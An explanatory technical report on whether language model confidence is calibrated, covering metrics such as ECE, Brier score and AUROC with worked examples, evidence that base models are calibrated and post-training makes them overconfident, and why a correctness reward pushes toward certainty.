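# Are language model outputs calibrated by default, and should calibration come from training or from a step after generation?

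## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes an answer by picking one token after another. Its wrong answers are often as fluent as its right ones, so users need some other sign of which to trust. A confidence, which is a number between 0 and 1 or a phrase that stands for one, is attached to an answer for this purpose. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence should be correct.

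Weather forecasters had the idea long before there were language models. Glenn Brier published a score for probability forecasts in 1950, and a 40% chance of rain still means that it rains on about 40% of the days with that forecast. For neural networks, the usual definition is the one that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote down. Let Ŷ be the network's prediction, Y the true answer and P̂ the confidence. Calibration is perfect if

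$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Calibration is a property of a set of answers rather than a single answer, and it depends on which set is chosen. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to every answer, and gets 90% of history questions and 50% of law questions right. It is perfectly calibrated on an even mixture of the two subjects, but overconfident by 20 percentage points on law questions alone. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the questions and the kind of confidence, since there is more than one kind.

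### Where the confidence comes from

A model's confidence in an answer can be measured in three ways, and any one of these measures could be calibrated while the others are not. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia (the figures here are invented). If the question comes with three lettered options and Canberra is option B, the probability the model assigns to "B" as the next token, say 0.72, is a token probability. If the person instead asks the question ten separate times without options, eight answers might mean Canberra, however they are worded, and two might mean Sydney. The share of answers that mean Canberra, 0.80, is a sampling-based confidence. If the person asks the model to write down how sure it is and it writes "95%", that figure is a verbalized confidence.

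Token probability is the only one of the three available without an extra request, but it is easy to interpret only when the whole answer is a single token. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used lettered options for this reason. Without visible options, a model divides its probability among all the ways of wording an answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". *How Can We Know When Language Models Know* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) gives a question whose correct answer, "devoted", received a probability of 0.04, while the near-synonym "dedicated" received 0.94.

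When an answer has several tokens, researchers must also choose how to combine the token probabilities into one score. Suppose an answer's three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The probability of the whole string is their product, 0.36. Products shrink as answers get longer, so many researchers use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.71 here. Another option is the lowest single probability, which is 0.5 here. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that this was the best of five such scores for judging repairs to computer code, where one wrong token can ruin the whole repair.

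Sampling-based confidence avoids the wording problem by grouping answers by meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled repeated answers from a model's unmodified probabilities, had a second language model reduce each one to a short standard form, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also grouped answers by meaning, but computed the entropy over the groups, which measures how widely the answers scatter. Both methods require generating several answers to every question.

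Verbalized confidence needs only a request, and it is what an ordinary user can see, since a chat window shows text and no probabilities.

Measured calibration can depend on the prompt, even for the same kind of confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five open models and four question sets, held each answer fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probability. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, along with a request for a confidence. Accuracy was unchanged because the answers were the same, but the token probabilities went from mostly too low to too high. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change also reversed whether the token probability or the verbalized confidence was better calibrated. A claim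 that one kind of confidence is better calibrated than the other is therefore of little use unless it specifies the prompt.

### How a model is made

A model's calibration depends on its stage of training as much as on which measure of confidence we use, because each stage optimizes something different.

The first and longest stage is pretraining. The developer runs the network over trillions of tokens of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or write more questions.

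Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoner. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. Training on preferences tends to follow. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the next step, in which the developer optimizes the language model against that reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead updates the model from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop.

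Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned judge with a program. *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook (Verma, 2026), gives as examples a unit test that checks whether code runs and an exact-match check on the final number. Developers use this stage mainly to build models that reason at length before they answer.

The full training sequence is public for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continuing on 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then extending the model to long documents. They then applied SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, base training took about 47 days and post-training about 9. The data for the middle phase of base training deliberately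 included instructions and worked reasoning, so even this base model was trained on a good deal of assistant-like text. Base training and post-training are distinguished by their objectives, and the text used in each can look quite similar.

### Measuring the gap

Every calibration metric in common use takes two inputs per answer, a confidence and a judgment of whether the answer is right. Each metric is calculated the same way for every task, but judging correctness is much harder for long text than for multiple-choice answers. To get both inputs for generated biographies, *LITCAB* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) splits them into separate claims, computes a confidence for each claim from the tokens that express it, and uses another model to check each claim against Wikipedia.

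Here is a case small enough to work by hand. A model answers 100 questions and uses only two levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0.10 |

The model is overconfident at both levels. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each group, or bin, by its size:

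$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr| = 0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.16$$

A score of zero means perfect calibration. Researchers often plot accuracy against confidence for the same bins in a reliability diagram. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it.

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

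$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer at 90% costs 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. At 60% the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. Added up over the 100 answers and divided by 100, the score is 0.254, and lower is better. That number is hard to interpret as it stands, but it splits exactly into three parts. Write p for the confidence of a group, a for the share of the group that is right, and ā for the share right overall, here 0.62. Then, with averages weighted by group size,

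$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\text{avg}\,(p-a)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\text{avg}\,(a-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{base uncertainty}}$$

Miscalibration is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.028. Resolution is 0.6 × 0.0064 + 0.4 × 0.0144 = 0.0096. It measures how much the groups differ in their real accuracy, which is what makes the confidence informative. Base uncertainty is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356 and depends only on how many answers are right. Miscalibration minus resolution plus base uncertainty is 0.028 − 0.0096 + 0.2356 = 0.254.

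Suppose a second model gives the same 100 answers but reports 62% confidence in each. Because 62% of the answers are right, its ECE is 0. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes the same point with a model that always reports 0.7. The second model also has a lower, and therefore better, Brier score than the first (0.2356 against 0.254), even though the first model's confidence separated better answers from worse. That separation, called resolution, lowered the first model's score by 0.0096, but miscalibration raised it by 0.028. If the first model had reported 70% and 50% instead of 90% and 60%, which is the kind of correction rescaling aims for, it would have scored 0.226, better than the second model.

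The constant model does not rank right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The example has 62 × 38 = 2,356 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 840 of them, and 1,156 are ties.

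| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 90% and 60% | 0.16 | 0.254 | 0.60 |
| Model with 62% throughout | 0 | 0.2356 | 0.50 |

AUROC measures whether correct answers tend to get higher confidence than incorrect ones, which ECE does not. It uses only the order of the confidences, so replacing 90% and 60% with 9% and 6% would leave it at 0.60. A low ECE alone, or a high AUROC alone, is therefore weak evidence that a confidence is good.

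The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which matters for training. Under such a rule, a forecaster minimizes the expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has a true probability q of being right and the forecaster reports p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Under the absolute difference |p − y|, a forecaster who believes an answer is 70% likely to be right expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%. The pretraining loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, is a proper scoring rule because, as Guo and colleagues note, only the true distribution minimizes it in expectation. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one does not depend on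 the model's confidence, though a developer can add a scoring rule to it.

ECE is not proper, and it depends on how the analyst chooses the bins. If we change the example so that 28 of the 40 answers at 60% are right, the model is underconfident by 0.10 in that group and overconfident by 0.20 in the other, and its ECE is still 0.16. With all 100 answers in one bin, the errors partly cancel. Average confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE drops to 0.08. Binning can affect the ECE of real models because their stated confidences cluster on a few round values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found that the ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 bins and 20.

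Small samples also add error, and *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) shows that this can push the estimate above or below the true value. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, describe how an exact forecaster can get a higher ECE than an uninformative one. If the true probabilities of a set of questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a forecaster who reports each one exactly still shows some ECE, because each bin holds few answers and its accuracy is noisy. A forecaster who says 50% to every question shows less, because all the answers fall in one bin. With 1,000 answers and ten bins, the two ECEs are about 0.03 and 0.01. A model with an ECE of 0.03 on a test of that size may therefore be perfectly calibrated. In the paper's tests on image classifiers, changing only the number of bins reversed the order of the models.

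### The argument under test

A good deal of work on language models starts from a short piece of reasoning about all this. Lin and colleagues put it in one sentence: deep learning models are "uncalibrated by default and therefore require post-hoc calibration techniques". Jiang and colleagues had set out both possible remedies six years earlier. They tested three language models of the time (T5, BART and GPT-2) on question answering, found their probabilities poorly calibrated, and tried to repair them by fine-tuning and by correction afterwards. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

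1. The default outputs of language models are miscalibrated.
2. Decisions based on those outputs need calibrated confidence.
3. Calibration can be changed only in the model's weights or outside them.
4. So a developer must either train the model further or correct its confidence after generation.

The claim that language model outputs are not calibrated by default is empirical, and one good measurement could disprove it as a general statement. The measurement would have to test a model as its developer released it, using one specified kind of confidence and the questions that matter. It would have to find accuracy close to confidence at every level, with enough answers per bin to rule out luck. Confidence would also have to be generally higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, because otherwise a model that always reported its average accuracy would pass. The claim also depends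 on what "default" means. *SupportCal* (2026) describes base models as generally better calibrated than the post-trained models made from them, so the claim might be true only of post-trained models.

The evidence may also be out of date. Lin and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues, whose best-known comparison found a 110-layer image classifier from the 2010s far more overconfident than a 5-layer one from the 1990s. But *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, observes that more recent networks are often better calibrated than the ones studied in this literature. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked developers' public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

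Some decisions need calibrated confidence. *Linguistic Calibration of Language Models* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that confident falsehoods lead users to worse choices. In the 100-answer example, suppose that acting on a right answer gains 1 and acting on a wrong one loses 4, so that acting is worthwhile only above 80% confidence. A user who trusts the stated confidence acts on the 60 answers at 90% and expects to gain 30. Because 42 of those answers are right and 18 are wrong, the user loses 30 instead.

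Other decisions don't require calibration. An editor with time to check only 40 of the answers should choose the 40 with 60% confidence. This would find 20 of the 38 errors, compared with about 15 in a random 40. The editor needs only the ranking of the confidences, not their values. Common uses in which only ranking matters, or in which the people or programs downstream act the same way whatever the number is, would be evidence against the premise.

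The claim that calibration can be changed only in a model's weights or outside them is close to true by definition, so data can hardly refute it, but it can still mislead. It suggests that a developer must choose one, when both are possible. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) applied four standard corrections to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with and without first changing the model itself, and found the two approaches complementary, although their gains did not always add up. The claim also omits the option of changing neither. If a model's verbalized confidence is poorly calibrated and its sampling-based confidence is well calibrated, a developer can use the sampling-based confidence instead. Whether that counts as a correction or as a better choice of default is partly a matter of wording, but a case in which it was enough would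 greatly weaken the conclusion.

### Which side of the line a method falls on

To choose between training and a step after generation, we have to assign each method to one of them, and the literature disagrees on how to do this. Liu and colleagues classify methods by whether they update the language model's weights. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) instead counts probes as training-based methods. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right. Training a probe does not change the language model's weights.

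From here on, this report calls a method post-hoc calibration if it leaves the weights of the model that writes the answer unchanged. Such methods include a formula that rescales a score, a count over repeated samples, a probe, and a separate network that grades answers. The grader can even be a fine-tuned copy of the original model, provided it only grades. A method is calibration training if it changes the answering model's weights so that its confidence will match its accuracy. Low-rank adapters, which fine-tune a model by adding a small correction to its weight matrices, count as calibration training when the adapted model writes the answer.

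LITCAB, a method from Liu and colleagues, is a borderline case of post-hoc calibration. It trains a single linear layer on top of the model's last layer and adds the new layer's output to the scores from which the model computes its token probabilities. The new layer has fewer than 2% as many parameters as the model. The method counts as post-hoc because the model's original weights don't change. But unlike plain rescaling of the scores, it can change which of several candidate answers has the highest probability.

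## Are pretrained models calibrated before any further training?

Early studies disagree about whether pretrained models are calibrated, mostly because they tested different models and used different probabilities. Desai and Durrett (2020) reported in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* that the models they tested were calibrated. Later that year, Jiang and colleagues tested other models, and their answer was "a relatively emphatic no". In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the questions had the right format.

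### Three early measurements

Desai and Durrett tested BERT and RoBERTa, two 110-million-parameter models that were pretrained to fill in hidden words in text. Every task had a short, fixed list of labels. One task was to classify whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A model's confidence was the probability it gave to the label it chose. On test questions from the same source as the training questions, the ECE was between 0.018 and 0.027. Calibration was worse on test sets from other sources. On the worst of these, RoBERTa had an ECE of 0.12, compared with 0.40 for a small network with no pretraining.

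They call these results "out-of-the-box", meaning that they did not rescale the probabilities afterwards. But they had already fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of the task, so they were measuring classifiers rather than base models. Their experiments are more useful as evidence about the training loss. With the ordinary logarithmic loss, RoBERTa's ECE on familiar questions was about 0.02. With label smoothing, which sets the target for the right label at 90% instead of 100%, it was between 0.06 and 0.09. A model that minimizes the smoothed loss has to report probabilities less extreme than the true ones, so some miscalibration on familiar questions is what we should expect. (On unfamiliar questions, where the models were overconfident, smoothing usually helped.)

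Jiang and colleagues tested models straight from pretraining, mainly a version of T5 with 3 billion parameters. For each multiple-choice question, they computed the probability of the full text of every candidate answer, then rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.231 for T5, 0.225 for BART and 0.244 for GPT-2. The models answered only 27% to 31% of the questions correctly, roughly what guessing among three or four options would achieve. T5 had learned to fill gaps in web text, and a question followed by a list of options was an unfamiliar kind of input. After fine-tuning on a range of question-answering datasets, T5 got 77% right and its ECE was 0.095. On a harder exam, where the fine-tuned model got only 44% right, its ECE was still 0.222.

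Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They measured a model's confidence in an option as the probability it assigned to that option's letter. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a broad collection of tasks, and on several exams. Calibration almost always improved with model size, and it improved further when the prompt included five solved examples.

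In the same experiments, calibration depended on the question format. It was worse when the models had to write out the chosen option instead of its letter, and when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely. Calibration was better when the models judged whether a proposed answer was true or false. The largest model did this well, except that it was overconfident when its probability was close to 0 or 1. When it judged its own answers without examples in the prompt, its probability of "true" was poorly calibrated and stayed near 50% for most answers, but with 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated.

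The poor result for T5 and the good result for the 52-billion-parameter model came from different measurements. Jiang and colleagues tested models that could barely do the task, and they used the probability of a whole string, which depends on how the answer is worded. Kadavath and colleagues used the probability of a single token from much larger models that could do the task. Their result is better evidence about current base models, but it applies only to questions that list the answer options.

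### From wordings to meanings

Outside exams, people rarely give a model a list of options. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple studied base models that answer in their own words (ICLR 2026). They used a definition of sampling-based confidence that let them prove things about it.

The definition needs a rule, which they call a collapsing function, that assigns every possible answer text to one of a finite number of classes. Every way of saying Paris belongs to one class, and every way of saying Rome belongs to another. If p(z) is the model's probability of writing the text z, its probability for class k is

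$$\pi(k) = \sum_{z \,\text{in class}\, k} p(z)$$

There are too many texts to add up, so the researchers estimated these sums from 50 sampled answers to each question. The confidence is the probability of the largest class, so it applies only to the most common answer. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7, but a user who asks once may get a different answer, and the 0.7 does not apply to that answer.

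### Why pretraining might produce calibration

Pretraining only optimizes the probability of the next token, so it is not obvious why the probabilities of whole meanings should be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by asking what would happen if they were not. Suppose that the model has 70% confidence on some set of questions, but its top answer is right on only 60% of them. Multiply the probability of every text in the top class by a factor s, and then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. This changes the average loss on these questions by

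$$\Delta(s) = -0.6 \ln s + \ln(0.7s + 0.3)$$

The first term applies to the 60% of questions where the correct text is in the top class, and the second comes from the rescaling. The loss is lowest at s = 0.643, where the model's confidence has dropped from 70% to exactly 60% and the average loss is lower by 0.023. The model could therefore have lowered its loss just by being less confident whenever it was 70% confident. Pretraining uses an enormous amount of computation to lower this loss, so it should already have made such a simple improvement.

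This works for any gap because the slope of the curve with respect to ln s at s = 1, where the model is unchanged, equals confidence minus accuracy. Here the slope is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and it would be zero only if confidence and accuracy were equal.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) uses a weaker form of the same argument. It compares how often texts above a single probability threshold occur in the training data and in the model's own output. The difference between the two frequencies equals the slope of the loss when the probabilities of those texts are scaled up or down, so it should be small for a well-trained model. This test is much easier to pass than a test for low ECE, since a model that gave every text the same probability would pass it. As evidence that real base models are better calibrated than this test requires, the paper reprints OpenAI's chart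 showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training.

### Which steps are proved

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when it has a property they call local loss optimality. A model has this property if no adjustment to the probability of the top class would lower its loss on those questions, where the amount of the adjustment depends only on the model's confidence in that class. The theorem holds for any model and any way of grouping answers.

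A second theorem covers models that are nearly optimal. Here it implies that if no such adjustment would lower the average loss by more than 0.02, the calibration error is at most 0.1. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05, the largest possible reduction must be below 0.005, a quarter as much. Small calibration errors therefore add very little to the loss, so we should not expect training to remove them completely.

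Two further steps, both conjectures, connect the theorem to real models. One is that pretraining reaches local loss optimality, at least for adjustments that are easy for the model to learn. An earlier proof about a simpler situation supports this. It showed, roughly, that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then none of those adjustments would improve the best network of a slightly larger size. Actual training does not search for the best possible network, so the proof makes the conjecture plausible but does not establish it.

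The other conjecture is about which adjustments are easy to learn. A language model cannot lower the probability of "all answers that mean Paris" directly, because it writes one token at a time. It has to change the probability of each token along the way. Nakkiran and colleagues worked out the change. Before rescaling, the model should multiply the probability of each possible next token by

$$1 + (s-1)\,g$$

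where g is the probability that the answer will end up in the top class if the model writes that token next. Take the example above, with s = 0.643. If the first token is "Paris", the answer is certain to mean Paris, so g is 1 and the factor is 0.643. If it is "Rome", g is 0 and the factor is 1. If it is "The", which could begin a sentence about either city, g might be 0.7, and the factor is 0.75.

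The researchers proved that a very small circuit could compute the formula if the values of g were available, but not that a model has those values or that training would find the circuit. The formula implies that a model can correct its confidence only if it can tell, before it starts to write, how likely it is to give each possible answer, though it doesn't need to know which one is correct. Base models should therefore be calibrated on questions where they can predict the distribution of their own answers from the question alone.

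The prediction covers only the confidence in the most common answer. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect base models to be calibrated on the probabilities of all the classes at once, because the number of possible adjustments would be too large for the model to learn.

### Testing the prediction

The researchers tested base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (facts chosen to be difficult for OpenAI's models). Each prompt contained five solved examples in the style the model was supposed to use: a single word or number, a full sentence, or chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used chain-of-thought only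 for mathematics. They ran more than 650 evaluations, each with up to 10,000 questions and 50 answers per question.

The second language model, which standardized the answers, was a post-trained Qwen model. For trivia and facts, it also judged whether two answers had the same meaning. The researchers did not need it for short and chain-of-thought answers in mathematics, because they could extract the final number or expression. They measured miscalibration with a smoothed version of ECE, which avoids sharp edges between bins and is on a similar scale to standard ECE.

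Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, with a word or with a sentence. The figures for three Qwen3 base models on competition mathematics are typical of the pattern:

| Base model | Word or number | Full sentence | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 |
| 8 billion | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| 14 billion | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 |

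With 10,000 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ordinary ECE of around 0.01, so the errors in the first two columns are close to the smallest this test can detect. The curves of accuracy against confidence also followed the diagonal. More confident answers were right more often, so the models weren't calibrated merely by always reporting their average accuracy. On all four datasets, the sampling-based confidence of base models that answer directly is therefore calibrated by default.

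The full-sentence results matter because they distinguish calibration on an answer's meaning from calibration on its wording. The researchers varied the sentence structure in the examples so that the models would phrase the same answer in many ways. Any one sentence therefore had a small probability that was hard to interpret, but the total probability for each meaning was still calibrated.

Model size had no clear effect on calibration. Base models with a billion parameters or fewer were also well calibrated, and a base model's accuracy did not correlate with its calibration error. A small model gets more questions wrong, but its answers to those questions also disagree with each other more. Kadavath and colleagues, however, found that larger models were better calibrated on questions with lettered options, possibly because small models are worse at learning the convention of answering with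 a letter. Answering a trivia question in a few words requires no such convention.

The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism more directly, on five Qwen2.5 base models and GSM8K. They trained a small low-rank adapter on each model to give the original model's final answer immediately after the question, using the original model's 50 answers, right or wrong, as training data. If the adapter could reproduce the spread of those answers, the original model could presumably predict that spread too. They repeated this for all three styles and compared each adapter's error with the original model's calibration error. The adapters did badly on the same combinations of model and style that were poorly calibrated, which were the models using chain-of-thought and the smallest model writing full sentences.

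This agrees with the theory, but the test has only 15 data points, all from one model family and one dataset. Most of the contrast is between chain-of-thought and direct answers, so any other difference between those two styles could have produced the same correlation.

### When the model reasons first

The mechanism fails with chain-of-thought because models cannot predict their final answers before they finish writing, as Nakkiran and colleagues write in their conference abstract. Writing out the reasoning is meant to produce an answer that the model could not have given immediately. At the first token, the model therefore cannot predict whether its solutions will mostly agree or mostly differ, so it cannot adjust its confidence for each case.

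The base models that reasoned were underconfident on both mathematics datasets. On GSM8K the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples agreed on it. For example, if 30 of 50 solutions reach the correct total and the other 20 make errors that lead to different totals, the confidence is 60%. If the most common answer is right on nearly every question like this, accuracy at 60% confidence is close to 100%. A user who acts only on answers above 80% confidence would discard many correct ones.

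The theory gives a condition under which calibration should appear, but calibration may also appear without it. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) compared four kinds of confidence in 20 models on scientific questions that require reasoning, and found that agreement between repeated answers remained reliable. Token probabilities were largely uninformative, which the paper attributes to instruction tuning. These results are not for base models, so they do not contradict the underconfidence described above, but they suggest that sampling-based confidence can remain reliable on some questions that require reasoning.

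### Questions and training outside the theory

The theorem relates confidence to loss on the same set of questions, but models are not pretrained on a single subject such as school mathematics. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that the training data are so large and varied that a base model behaves as if it had trained on each of the test sets. This is reasonable for trivia and common types of mathematics problem, but they do not expect it to hold for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. If most of the texts that answer a question repeat the same false belief, a model lowers its loss by giving that belief a high probability, so its samples will give the same wrong answer.

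Kadavath and colleagues found large base models well calibrated on TruthfulQA, but they showed the models the possible answers and used the probability of an answer's letter as the measure of confidence. Choosing between a misconception and the truth when both are visible is a different task from answering freely. Their result shows that misconceptions don't always cause miscalibration, but it doesn't establish how well calibrated base models are when they answer such questions freely.

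The argument also depends on when training stops. The image classifiers that Guo and colleagues found overconfident were trained with a logarithmic loss too. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference from language models to what developers monitor. Language model developers watch the loss on text that the model has not trained on and stop before it rises, whereas image classifier developers watch the error rate and often continue training while the loss on new images rises. That loss is then no longer at a minimum, so the theorem gives no reason to expect calibration.

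This may also explain why Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) disagree, concluding in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* that pretrained models do not learn to become calibrated. They varied six factors, including model size, the number of training steps and whether the model had any pretraining, and found that confidence kept increasing during training whether the predictions were right or wrong. Their experiments followed models as they trained on particular tasks. The results are therefore a good reason to doubt that calibration survives long fine-tuning on a small dataset, but weaker evidence about a base model that has not been fine-tuned.

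The datasets that Nakkiran and colleagues used all have short final answers, so their results do not show whether a base model would be calibrated over the many claims in an essay. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) addresses long outputs, but it uses "calibration" for a different property, in which the entropy of the text a model generates equals its loss on real text. The paper cites a 2020 finding that the two matched in the first steps of a generated text, but that the entropy per step rose as the text grew longer.

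A calibrated base model can still be wrong often. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays. A calibrated model that has not learned someone's birthday spreads its probability over many dates. Nearly every date it generates is wrong, but repeated answers disagree, so confidence measured by sampling is correctly low. That confidence is useful only to someone who samples enough answers to see them disagree.

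These experiments also differed from an ordinary chat. Every prompt included five solved examples, and the models sampled from their unmodified probabilities. Many applications lower the temperature, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Repeated answers then agree more often whether or not they are right, so a given level of agreement would no longer mean the same thing.

Nakkiran and colleagues do not study verbalized confidence, and the argument from loss does not obviously extend to it. Minimizing training loss teaches a base model to predict what a person would write, including when it adds "I'm 90% sure" to an answer. That number can be a very good prediction of what people write and still have little to do with how often the model is right.

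## What does post-training do to calibration?

The best-known evidence that post-training damages calibration is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested the base model and the post-trained model on the same subset of MMLU, using the probability of each option's letter as the confidence in that option. The base model's ECE was 0.007 and the post-trained model's was 0.074. The two versions were about equally accurate on average on the multiple-choice exams in the same report, so the difference in ECE probably came from a change in confidence rather than in knowledge. OpenAI said it used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) but withheld the details of the method and data, so we can't tell from the charts which part of post-training was responsible.

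Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, made the same kind of comparison on newer open models. They also read the probabilities of the option letters on MMLU. To separate the effect of training from the effect of the chat format, they tested each post-trained model twice, once with the plain prompt that they gave the base model and once with the markers that divide a conversation into turns. The ECEs were:

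| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training added 0.131 to the ECE on average, and the chat format added another 0.027. The Brier score also got worse for all six models, even though all six became more accurate. These chat models' token probabilities on exam questions are therefore miscalibrated by default. The increase in ECE varied widely, from 0.05 for the larger Llama to 0.36 for the smaller Gemma.

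### Why a reward for correctness produces certainty

Suppose a model faces 100 questions that it cannot tell apart. Each has two possible answers, and A is right for 60 of them and B for 40. Let p be the probability that the model gives to A. If the developer trains the model on the correct answers with the ordinary cross-entropy loss (the logarithmic loss used in pretraining), the average loss is

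$$-0.6 \ln p - 0.4 \ln(1-p)$$

The average log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of p = 0.6, where the loss equals 0.67. At p = 0.99 it is 1.85, because the model gave B almost no chance on the 40 questions where B was correct. Training to reduce the loss therefore moves the model towards the calibrated probability.

Now suppose the developer instead lets the model answer, and gives it a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is

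$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

Suppose A is the right answer to 60% of a set of two-choice questions, and a model answers A with probability p on each one. At p = 0.6, the model gets 52% of the questions right. Its accuracy rises with p, reaching 60% when it always answers A. Always answering A is therefore better by the developer's measure, but the token probability and the sampling-based confidence are then both 100% on questions where the accuracy is 60%.

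Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the weight of the penalty and the starting model was calibrated, the best odds of A against B are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.6}{0.4}\; e^{\,0.2/\beta}$$

The probability of A rises from 0.60 to 0.65 with β = 1, to 0.92 with β = 0.1, and to 0.99 with β = 0.05. So how overconfident the model becomes depends on β, which developers choose for other reasons, and on how long they train.

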